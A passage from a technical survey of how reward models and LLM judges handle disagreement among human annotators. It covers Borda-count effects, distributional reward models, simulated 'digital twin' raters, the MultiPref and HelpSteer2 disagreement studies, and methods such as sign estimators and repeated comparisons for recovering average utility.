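| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
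| Categorical, using a low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, compared with 98 when trained on helpfulness labels alone and 7 when trained on harmlessness labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda count, since a harmful answer often beats a refusal on helpfulness. Whether these preferences are errors under average utility depends on how much worse the harm is than the loss of help. Most people would say it is much worse for prompts like these, but that judgment doesn't come from the data.

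As expected, r² fell when the labels mixed the two objectives. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop is useful evidence of conflict, but the level means little by itself, because the categorical model has the same r² on harmlessness labels alone as the mean-and-variance model has on the mixture. One reason may be that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the categorical model with a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which would lower r² on any dataset.

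The mixed objectives represent a population where half the annotators care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness. Real annotators rarely fall into two such separate groups. The experiment is from 2023, so its error rates describe small reward models and chatbot responses of that time, not current systems.

### What reading a low quantile does

The improvement in safety came from ranking responses by the 0.01 quantile of the predicted distribution, the level that only 1 percent of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so a response with a wide distribution needs a much higher mean to rank higher. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the mean instead, both distributional models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did.

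In one example from the paper, the mean-and-variance model gives the harmful response a higher mean than the safe one, but also a wider distribution, because the two objectives disagree about it. Its low quantile is therefore below the safe response's. Across all 187 pairs in the test, the standard model ranked the harmful response higher in 47. Ranking by the low quantile reduced that number to 25 with the categorical model and 38 with the mean-and-variance model, though with so few pairs the smaller improvement could be chance. The categorical model's low-quantile ranking agreed with raters on helpfulness only 2 percentage points less often than the standard model's ranking.

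Ranking by a low quantile is a sensible precaution against harmful responses, but it doesn't bring the ranking closer to average utility in general. It lets any group larger than 1 percent of the annotators veto a response. If 95 percent of annotators rated the risky joke 5 and the other 5 percent rated it 1, the joke would average 4.8 and win 95 percent of its comparisons with the pun. But its 0.01 quantile would be 1 and the pun's would be 3, so the pun would rank higher. The response with information about Pell Grants would also stay below the one without it, because most students slightly dislike reading the information and the low quantile doesn't reflect the large gain to the others.

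### Simulated people built from surveys

Aouad and colleagues tried to make the invented annotators more realistic. They started from a set of more than 2,000 "digital twins" that Toubia and others had built, each consisting of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic behaviour. They selected 200 of these people, half to cover the variety in the set and half at random.

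GPT-4o-mini was given a summary of each person's survey answers and asked which of two chatbot responses, taken from Anthropic's helpfulness data, that person would find more helpful. The probability it gave to each option, rather than only its answer, was recorded for 43,834 pairs. In an example about an unpleasant boss, one simulated person prefers the longer reply with 85 percent probability, and another with 50 percent.

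To turn these probabilities into utilities, Aouad and colleagues represented each response by 2,880 numerical features from the last layer of another language model, gpt-oss-20b. They then found the weights for each person that best reproduced that person's probabilities under a personal Bradley-Terry model. They treated these 200 sets of weights as the true preferences and used their average to calculate the true average utility of every response. Finally, they drew simulated annotators from the 200, had each choose between the responses in five pairs, and fitted a standard Bradley-Terry model to those choices alone to try to recover the average.

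With 200,000 comparisons, the fitted weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average weights, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. The fitted scores ranked about 12 percent of the pairs in the opposite order from average utility. The sign estimator, an alternative that penalises wrongly predicted choices instead of fitting win rates, reduced the angle to just over 41 degrees and the share of misranked pairs to about 8 percent.

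For ranking responses like these, the share of pairs put in the wrong order matters more than the angle, which makes the errors look larger than they are in practice. If the differences between responses were spread evenly over all the features, an error of 63 degrees would put 63/180, or 35 percent, of pairs in the wrong order. The actual share is 12 percent, about a third of that, presumably because real responses differ mainly on features whose fitted weights are about right.

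It is also unclear how much of the 12 percent is due to differences between people. The simulated people mostly agreed, and the choice probabilities of two random people differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Aouad and colleagues therefore exaggerated the differences while keeping the average preferences the same.

| Variance of the simulated people's preferences | Angle, standard fit | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misranked, standard fit | Pairs misranked, sign estimator |
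|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times as large | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times as large | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times as large | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Disagreement clearly causes some misranking, since the standard fit misranks about 50 percent more pairs at the highest level of variation than at the lowest. But quadrupling the variance raised the error rate by only 1 percentage point, which suggests that most of the original 12 percent has some other cause, such as limited data or imperfect training. Both are likely when a program estimates 2,880 weights from single votes. If so, part of the sign estimator's advantage may also come from easier training rather than from handling disagreement better. A run in which all 200 people shared the average preferences would settle this, but the lowest level in the table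 already includes the people's own variation.

Aouad and colleagues also tried a method that uses the annotators' identities to group those who make similar choices, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group and averages the results. Using two groups improved on the standard fit, but using three or five did worse than using two, perhaps because each group then had too little data. The sign estimator did better than all of these, although the simulated people's preferences don't meet the symmetry condition that its guarantee requires.

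### What a simulated annotator's utility measures

With digital twins, the experimenters know the true average, so they can measure how far each fitting method's estimate is from it and compare methods, which they couldn't do with a dataset of real choices. The test also uses real chatbot responses and ordinary training, so it gives some idea of the errors that arise outside worst-case examples.

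The twins can't show how strongly real people feel, because the strength of a preference is calculated from the language model's confidence in its answer. A probability of 85 percent becomes a utility gap of about 1.7, whether the person who took the survey would find the better reply slightly more pleasant or would be spared a serious mistake by it. A low-income student's twin might prefer the reply with Pell Grant information with 99 percent probability, which gives a gap of 4.6, and a richer student's twin might prefer the reply without it with the same probability. The two would count equally in the average, although the information could be worth thousands of dollars to the first student and would only take the second a few seconds to read.

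Even the direction of the preferences is uncertain. Toubia and others found that language models could predict a person's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88 percent accuracy, but choosing between two chatbot responses is a different task. Language models also tend to vary less in their preferences than people do, so 200 copies of GPT-4o-mini with different instructions probably disagree less than 200 people would. Many of the prompts, such as one asking for films set in space, are also unlikely to produce responses that some people love and others hate. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often crossing causes misranking among real annotators. In the 2026 version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues also report that the sign estimator predicted choices better than the standard method on real human-feedback datasets, but the true average utilities in those datasets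 are unknown.

### Changing disagreement while average utility stays fixed

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated responses with known average utilities and spreads. They trained some models only on comparisons and another on comparisons plus two coarse quality labels for each response. Only the model with the extra labels recovered both the averages and the spreads.

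In a mean-and-variance model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the win rates and the order of the means unchanged. The predicted spreads therefore shouldn't be read as absolute quantities, but this doesn't show that comparisons misrank normally distributed utilities.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, isolated the effect of disagreement more cleanly. They created populations that value five chatbots on a scale from 0 to 1, with the two closest averages always 0.015 apart. They varied the populations from complete agreement to strong disagreement without changing any chatbot's average utility, so if a method needs more data as disagreement increases, disagreement must be the cause.

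They used this design to compare four methods in which each user compares the same two chatbots on the same task several times. The simplest method estimates each user's utility difference from the repeated choices, limits the estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1, and averages over users. It needed many more repetitions per user when disagreement was strong, while the number the other three methods needed hardly changed. If a user's true difference is 1, random variation in the choices can push the estimate below 1, but the limit stops it from going above 1, so the method understates the strongest preferences. Estimating each user's utility difference separately therefore doesn't guarantee that strong preferences get their full weight.

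Aiyer and Shao also built a population from votes on Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each group, and used the scores as the utilities of five chatbots. The simplest method again did worse when they made the problem harder by changing the mixture of tasks, even though the chatbots' average utilities stayed the same. But each group's scores pool the votes of everyone who compared chatbots on those prompts, so this population contains differences between kinds of task, not between people.

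None of the four methods is the standard fit that pools single votes from many annotators. Running the standard fit on the same populations would measure how much misranking comes from disagreement alone, which the digital-twin study leaves uncertain.

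## Evidence from real annotators who disagree

Measuring how often real people disagree in a way that could cause misranking requires datasets that keep each annotator's answers. Most public preference datasets had one annotator per pair or published only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual answers behind two datasets, with help from the datasets' creators, and tested how reward models handle pairs on which annotators disagree.

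### How often annotators disagree, and about what

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, chose the better response or called a tie, and marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of 1 point between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

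Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better, unless all the preferences are slight. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Utility distributions are most likely to cross on pairs where at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other. These made up 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs set aside for testing, and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2.

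A panel of annotators can split when utility curves don't cross and agree when they do. In the earlier Thurstone example, one response dominates another and wins 76 percent of comparisons, yet a panel of four would split 66 percent of the time. If 5 percent of people hate the risky joke and the rest love it, the curves cross, but 81 percent of four-person panels contain nobody who hates it.

Three of the researchers read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often several per pair.

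| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two levels of detail on Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
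| Safety | Whether to explain ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| The chatbot's abilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two styles of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm that some annotators may have missed | 14% | 24% |

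With 50 pairs per dataset, a figure such as 38 percent could easily be off by 13 points. The researchers also labelled only pairs that annotators disagreed on, so the table doesn't show whether length differences are less common among pairs they agree on. Still, errors account for a minority of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences.

The most common causes of disagreement are probably not the most serious. Someone who prefers short answers may lose little from a long one, whereas a refusal can be useless to one person and appropriate to another. The share of pairs on which annotators disagree is therefore a poor measure of how much average utility is at stake.

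### How confident reward models are about divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Bradley-Terry reward models from the open-weight, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained one on the majority verdict for each pair and another on every annotator's vote. The table gives the average win rate each model predicted for the response it scored higher, so 50 percent would mean no preference.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority verdicts | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority verdicts | HelpSteer2, all votes |
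|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident on the divided pairs.

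Majority verdicts explain some of this, because they turn a 3–1 split into a plain win and the reward model never sees the dissenting vote. The MultiPref model that learned from majority verdicts predicted an average win rate of 76 percent for its preferred responses, but matched only 66 percent of annotators' choices. For the version that learned from all votes, both figures were about 65 percent. (The comparison is rough, since a tie has no right answer.)

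Using all the votes therefore seems to fix the overconfidence on average, but it doesn't help the model distinguish pairs that divide people from pairs they agree on. In a panel of four, the majority's share of the vote is at most 75 percent when annotators disagree and 100 percent when they agree. The all-votes model predicted about 66 percent for both kinds of pair.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows a small reward gap between two responses when annotators are divided and a large gap when they nearly all agree, so it doesn't force this result. The models apparently failed to learn from the text which differences people disagree about.

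### A model that learns from ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues also trained mean-and-variance models like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but changed the training method so that it uses every label instead of only wins and losses. A's lead over B across annotators is still normally distributed around the difference between the two predicted means, but its variance now includes a correlation, ρ:

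variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

A lead between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as "slightly better", and anything higher as "significantly better". The same cut-offs apply in reverse when B leads. This gives a predicted share of annotators for each label. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and the labels annotators gave.

Suppose A and B have the same mean and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts 76 percent ties and almost no significant preferences. If both are 1.5, it predicts 19 percent ties, with 24 percent of annotators significantly preferring each response. The win rate is 50–50 in both cases, so only the ties and the strengths of preference distinguish them. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the spreads, which can't be determined from wins and losses alone, but the cut-off values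 are arbitrary. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn such cut-offs from data instead, but their model gives each response a single score and so doesn't represent a spread across annotators.

The term with ρ accounts for correlation between the values an annotator gives the two responses. When people who like A also tend to like B, A's lead over B varies less between annotators than the two separate spreads suggest. Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they chose by testing. This is a crude substitute for measuring the correlation, and it can never be negative. But someone who wants the chatbot to comply with a request probably dislikes a refusal, and vice versa, which makes the correlation negative. The model then has to overestimate each response's spread to fit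 the disagreement.

The next table compares how well the models detect divided pairs. For single-score models, a small gap between the two scores indicates division. The mean-and-variance models combine the gap with the two predicted spreads. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random undivided pair, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicts correctly.

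| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Least-squares fit to all ratings | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean-and-variance, wins and losses only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, all labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
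| Categorical, five rating levels | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because they also predict a small gap for pairs that people agree are ties. The new mean-and-variance model did better, but its score of 0.615 is still weak. Given one divided pair and one undivided pair, it would pick out the divided one only about 62 percent of the time.

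The new model's accuracy on MultiPref was 0.664, practically the same as the 0.663 of the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts. The study therefore shows that standard reward models can be overconfident about divisive pairs, but not that they rank responses in the opposite order from their average utility. Accuracy couldn't reveal such a reversal, because it measures agreement with the votes.

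On HelpSteer2, the least-squares model, which estimates average ratings, and the all-votes Bradley-Terry model, which estimates win rates, matched annotators' preferences almost equally often, 67.5 and 67.8 percent of the time. If the response with the higher average rating often lost the majority vote, the least-squares model should have matched fewer of the votes. This is only weak evidence that such reversals are uncommon, because both models make many errors and a scale from 1 to 5 can't record a very large gain or loss.

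### Judges that write a verdict

Developers also ask language models to compare responses in writing, and these judges behave similarly even though they don't use the Bradley-Terry formula. With a prompt from a Chatbot Arena benchmark, a judge named a winner in 73.8 percent of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, 73.1 percent where they agreed on a winner, and 42.6 percent where most called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3 percent of pairs where annotators disagreed, 64.6 percent where they agreed on a winner, and 51.9 percent where most called a tie.

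The judges favoured some types of response over others. In divided MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judges preferred compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. For unclear prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, while those that asked for clarification scored 6.9.

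Zhang and colleagues then used their categorical model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. A developer whose chatbot deliberately refuses such requests would lose points for a policy that many users support.

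Judges are more reliable when people agree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On a two-way version of the task, the judge scored 0.93 where everyone agreed and 0.80 where only a majority did. Part of that drop is unavoidable because the reference label is less certain when annotators disagree.

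### Divided pairs that never reach training

Some developers remove disagreement from the data before training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar ratings. They excluded the 10 percent of pairs where those three ratings differed by more than two points, and the 22 percent where the rounded average was zero.

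The filtering rule raised the agreement statistic from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it also exaggerates the majority's lead on polarizing pairs. If three of five annotators say one response is much better than the other and two say it is much worse, the rule keeps only the three matching answers and records a unanimous strong preference.

Suppose the developer has many pairs with the same 60–40 split as the risky joke and the pun, and strong preferences on both sides. With three annotators per pair, the rule keeps a pair only when all three agree. All three favour the joke 21.6 percent of the time and the pun 6.4 percent of the time. The joke therefore wins 77 percent of the remaining pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives it a lead of 1.22 instead of 0.41. With five annotators, the rule keeps every pair, and the lead is 0.77.

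Wang and colleagues' rule was reasonable, since dissenting answers are sometimes mistakes. Their reward model topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it had the lowest AUROC of any model (0.400), as one would expect if the filtering had removed disagreement from its training data. But the model also differs from the others in size and training, so the filtering may not be the cause.

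### Disagreement without different tastes

People also disagree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called it much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

If a person follows a settled preference with the same probability on each occasion, 68 percent agreement means they follow it 80 percent of the time. Four people who all preferred the same response would then split on 59 percent of pairs, more than the 39 percent that were divided in MultiPref. The 68 percent comes from ten people judging a different task, so we can't use it to estimate how noisy MultiPref is, but the calculation shows that people with the same tastes can still disagree often.

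Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no stable preference to report. One person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings for chatbot responses, rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with the same meaning. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent.

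Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 PRISM ratings that had changed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 57 percent of these changes to the absence of any real preference. Another 32 percent seemed to come from preferences that people formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The errors may also bias the results in one direction. PluriHarms annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is linked to permissive judgments. But part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

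Random error in ratings increases disagreement but doesn't always make the distributions cross. If A dominates B and the errors in their ratings are independent and have the same distribution, A still dominates in the measured ratings. Error can create a crossing only if it is larger for one response than for the other. That could happen if people have a clear opinion of one response and rate the other almost at random. Repeating some questions for the same annotators would help distinguish such error from disagreement in which some people reliably love a response and others reliably hate it.

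### Testing for crossing directly

With individual ratings, the basic test is to draw both responses' survival curves from the sample and see whether they cross. Small samples cross by chance, however. If two responses have identical distributions on a fine scale and n independent people rate each of them, the probability that the sample curves cross is

1 − 2/(n + 1).

Samples from two identical distributions cross 50 percent of the time with three raters, 60 percent with four, 67 percent with five and 92 percent with 25. The rate rises because larger samples have more chances to cross by tiny amounts. A useful test for crossing must therefore require a convincing lead in each direction.

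Four raters per response are too few to show that two rating distributions cross. In the clearest possible case, the polarizing response gets two ratings of 1 and two of 5, and the bland one gets four ratings of 3. But if both responses had the same distribution, the two lowest ratings would both belong to the polarizing response 21 percent of the time. With 25 raters per response, the five lowest ratings would all belong to it by chance only 2.5 percent of the time, so the test could detect a minority of about one in five raters who dislike the response.

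A researcher could test whether crossing occurs even in a dataset with few raters per pair, such as HelpSteer2. For each pair, they could use half the raters to estimate response A's lead over response B in the share of ratings above 2, use the other half to estimate A's lead in the share above 4, and multiply the two leads. If one response dominates, the true leads can't have opposite signs, so their product can't be negative. Because different people supply the two estimates, their random errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. A clearly negative average would show that some pairs cross, but not which ones.

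Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether utility distributions cross for chatbot responses, but several recent datasets come close to having the data for one. *DARC* (2026) collected five satisfaction ratings per response, from 0 to 10, from people with deliberately varied backgrounds. It measures the spread of ratings and the low end of the distribution, but five raters are too few to test for crossing in any single pair of responses.

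In *StereoTales* (2026), people and language models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. People's ratings of the same item had an average standard deviation of 1.00, while the items' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.59. By the r² measure from the previous section, differences between items account for at most about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. For the language models, they account for at most about 60 percent, which supports the worry that simulated annotators disagree too little. Some of the variation among people may come from those who rate everything as more harmful than others do, which needn't make any curves cross.

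PluriHarms has enough raters, since nearly all of its 100 annotators rated both requests in each of the seven pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. But the annotators rated how harmful they think a request is, not how much they value a response.

The best candidate for this evidence is the dataset from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), built from open-ended requests, many of them for creative writing. For each of 50 prompts, it has 15 responses with 25 ratings each, which allows 5,250 comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It also has 25 direct choices for each of 500 pairs of responses.

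Jiang and colleagues used these data to test whether existing reward models agree with people, not whether utilities cross. The best reward model had a rank correlation of 0.40 with people's preferences on all 500 pairs, but only 0.17 on the 325 most divided pairs. Reward models' scores also matched the average ratings of single responses less well where people disagreed. The correlation was about zero in one of the most divided subsets, though the smallest of these subsets contains only 15 responses.

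A fall like this doesn't show that disagreement makes reward models misrank responses, because the most divided pairs have nearly even votes. People's average preferences on those pairs are all close to zero, leaving little order to predict. Scores based only on the probability an ordinary language model gives to a response also fell, from 0.43 to 0.27 for one model. A more informative analysis would find pairs whose rating curves clearly cross and compare them with non-crossing pairs whose average ratings are equally far apart. If reward models more often gave the higher score to the response with the lower average rating in the crossing pairs, that would be direct evidence of the misranking Siththaranjan and colleagues predict.

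## What it would take to recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it has. Correcting this kind of misranking therefore requires assuming something about the annotators or asking them for other kinds of information.

### The same votes from different populations

In the Pell Grant example, the grant information raised average utility by 1.2 because the low-income students gained 10 units each. If they gained only 2 units each, the information would lower average utility by 0.4. Every student makes the same choice in both populations, so the data are identical. A method that orders the responses correctly for one population therefore orders them wrongly for the other. Recording students' names or repeating the question wouldn't help, because each student's choices would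 still be the same in both populations.

This proof assumes that annotators always choose the response they value more. If they sometimes make mistakes, those mistakes give some information about how strongly they prefer a response, but not enough to recover average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the result to any model in which the probability of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in utility between the two responses.

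For example, suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model with β = 4.6, as in the earlier distortion examples. Forty percent of users get 1 more unit of utility from A than from B, and they choose A 99 percent of the time. The other 60 percent get 0.34 more from B than from A, and they choose A 17 percent of the time. The votes split 50–50, although A's average utility is about 0.20 higher than B's (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.34). If A and B are swapped, B's average utility is about 0.20 higher and the votes still split 50–50.

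An argument by Aiyer and Shao implies that, at this level of consistency, such votes can hide a lead of at most about 0.20. If β were 1, users would choose their favourite over their least favourite only 73 percent of the time, and the largest hidden lead would be about 0.02. Comparisons therefore hide more about average utility when people choose more consistently.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

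The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no new data. It replaces the standard cross-entropy loss with a 0-1 loss, which counts the comparisons in which the rejected response scores higher, regardless of the margin.

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the response that the majority prefers gets the higher score. If the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, ranking by average utility minimizes the loss across all pairs. Joint symmetry, the condition from the earlier section on reversals, guarantees that the majority has this preference.

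The sign estimator corrects the errors that come from averaging win rates. When only 12 percent of annotators rated the limerick 4, a standard fit put the pun above the risky joke because the pun beat the limerick so often. The sign estimator would put the risky joke first, because the joke wins both of its comparisons. But it would still rank the Pell Grant information below the alternative, because most annotators prefer the alternative even though its average utility is lower.

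Aouad and colleagues also bound the error when utility is a weighted sum of features. The angle between the estimated and true average weights shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. For earlier methods that make weaker assumptions, they describe the rate as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. But the constants in the new bound depend on the number of features, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons a large reward model needs.

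The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise because a small change in the scores usually leaves the loss unchanged. Aouad and colleagues replace its step with a smooth curve that they gradually steepen during training. The estimator performed well on simulated people, but those results don't show how well it would work when a small minority cares far more than everyone else.

### Asking the same person again

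If each annotator compares the same two responses several times, a developer can see how consistent that annotator is. Under a separate Bradley-Terry model for each annotator, someone who chooses response A nine times in ten has a stronger preference than someone who chooses it six times in ten.

Two comparisons per person aren't always enough to tell which response has the higher average utility. In the 40–60 example, 41 percent of users choose A both times, and the same percentage do in the mirror-image population. A third comparison distinguishes the two populations, because 39 percent of users choose A all three times if A has the higher average, and 34 percent do if B has.

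Aiyer and Shao explain how many comparisons a developer needs in general. Someone who chooses A with probability p chooses it k times in a row with probability p^k. With d comparisons per person, the data reveal the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, but no more. The person's utility difference is

(1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)) = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …],

where q is 1 − p. Each additional comparison lets the developer estimate one more term of this series. The remaining terms shrink exponentially, so each tenfold reduction in the error costs about the same number of extra comparisons. To order two responses whose averages differ by a small gap, the necessary number therefore grows as log(1/gap). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

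If A wins W of d comparisons, the obvious estimate of the utility difference is (log W − log(d − W))/β, which is infinite when A wins them all. One of their methods replaces log W and log(d − W) with the harmonic numbers for W and d − W, where the harmonic number for n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Three wins and one loss then give 0.83/β instead of 1.10/β, and four wins give 2.08/β instead of infinity. The average of these estimates over many people equals the sum of the first d terms of the series exactly.

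In a simulation with strong disagreement and a gap of 0.002, the harmonic method needed 12 comparisons per person. The simplest method, which limits each estimate to the possible range before averaging, needed 24,576. A third method, which stops after a random number of comparisons and gives more weight to the later ones, needed an average of 2.24 per person and a maximum of 12.

The logarithm hides how the number of comparisons needed depends on β. All these simulations set β to 1. At β = 4.6, each term of the series can be as little as 1 percent smaller than the one before it for people with the strongest preferences, so the harmonic method would need far more comparisons. In the extreme case, a person always chooses the same response, and repeating the comparison gives no information about how strongly they prefer it.

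Aiyer and Shao also simulated repeated comparisons for the five chatbots whose utilities they had estimated from Chatbot Arena votes. The two closest average utilities differed by 0.005. With the Arena's actual mixture of prompts and unlimited contexts (each context being one user with one task), the harmonic, random-stopping and simplest methods needed only one comparison per context. A fourth method, which calibrates its estimates against the worst case, needed 16.

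With one comparison per context, the simplest method failed only when Aiyer and Shao moved the mixture at least 90 percent of the way towards one they had designed to defeat it. It then needed 96 comparisons per context, while the harmonic and random-stopping methods needed four. With 32 comparisons per context on the hardest mixture, the harmonic method ranked all five chatbots correctly in 60 percent of simulations with 100,000 contexts (3.2 million comparisons) and in 99.95 percent with a million contexts (32 million comparisons). The Arena's January 2024 dataset had only 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

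Repeated comparisons also have to be independent, which they aren't if people remember their answers. The method also assumes that everyone has the same β, so that equal consistency means equal strength of feeling. A student who always chooses the grant information and another who always chooses the alternative would count equally, even if the first had much more to gain. The small study that repeated comparisons after three days suggests only that, within one person, consistency reflects strength of feeling.

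Repeating questions can also help show why a vote is split. Annotators who have no preference but must choose add to the apparent disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how repeated questions and an option to abstain can help distinguish these annotators from people with lasting differences in taste.

### Knowing which annotators are alike

Shirali and colleagues divide users into types whose members have similar utilities, and first ask which ways of combining the types' utilities give training a well-defined target. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of one type's utilities doesn't change the data, and a sensible target shouldn't change either. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' utilities (plus a constant) meet this requirement.

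If we rank responses by the utility of the worst-off type, the ranking can change even when nobody's choices do. Suppose one type values A at 3 and B at 1, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest values are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher. If we add 5 to both of the second type's values, nobody would choose differently, but the lowest values become 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher.

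The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight people equally but call the choice a social and policy question. The theorem also doesn't rule out Borda count, because a response's Borda count depends on the utilities of other responses as well as its own. Shirali and colleagues consider that dependence a practical drawback. They estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that a different mixture of alternatives could change the Borda ranking of the answers to 306 of the questions.

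Average utility has no such dependence, but training for it takes information about who gave each answer. The smallest amount that Shirali and colleagues use is two comparisons by the same person, which can be about different prompts. These let them correct DPO for disagreement, using the approximation

win rate of A over B ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V,

where m is A's lead in average utility, V is the variance of that lead across users, σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. Standard DPO leaves out the second term. A separate model learns how often one person would make particular choices in two given comparisons, and its predictions supply an estimate of V.

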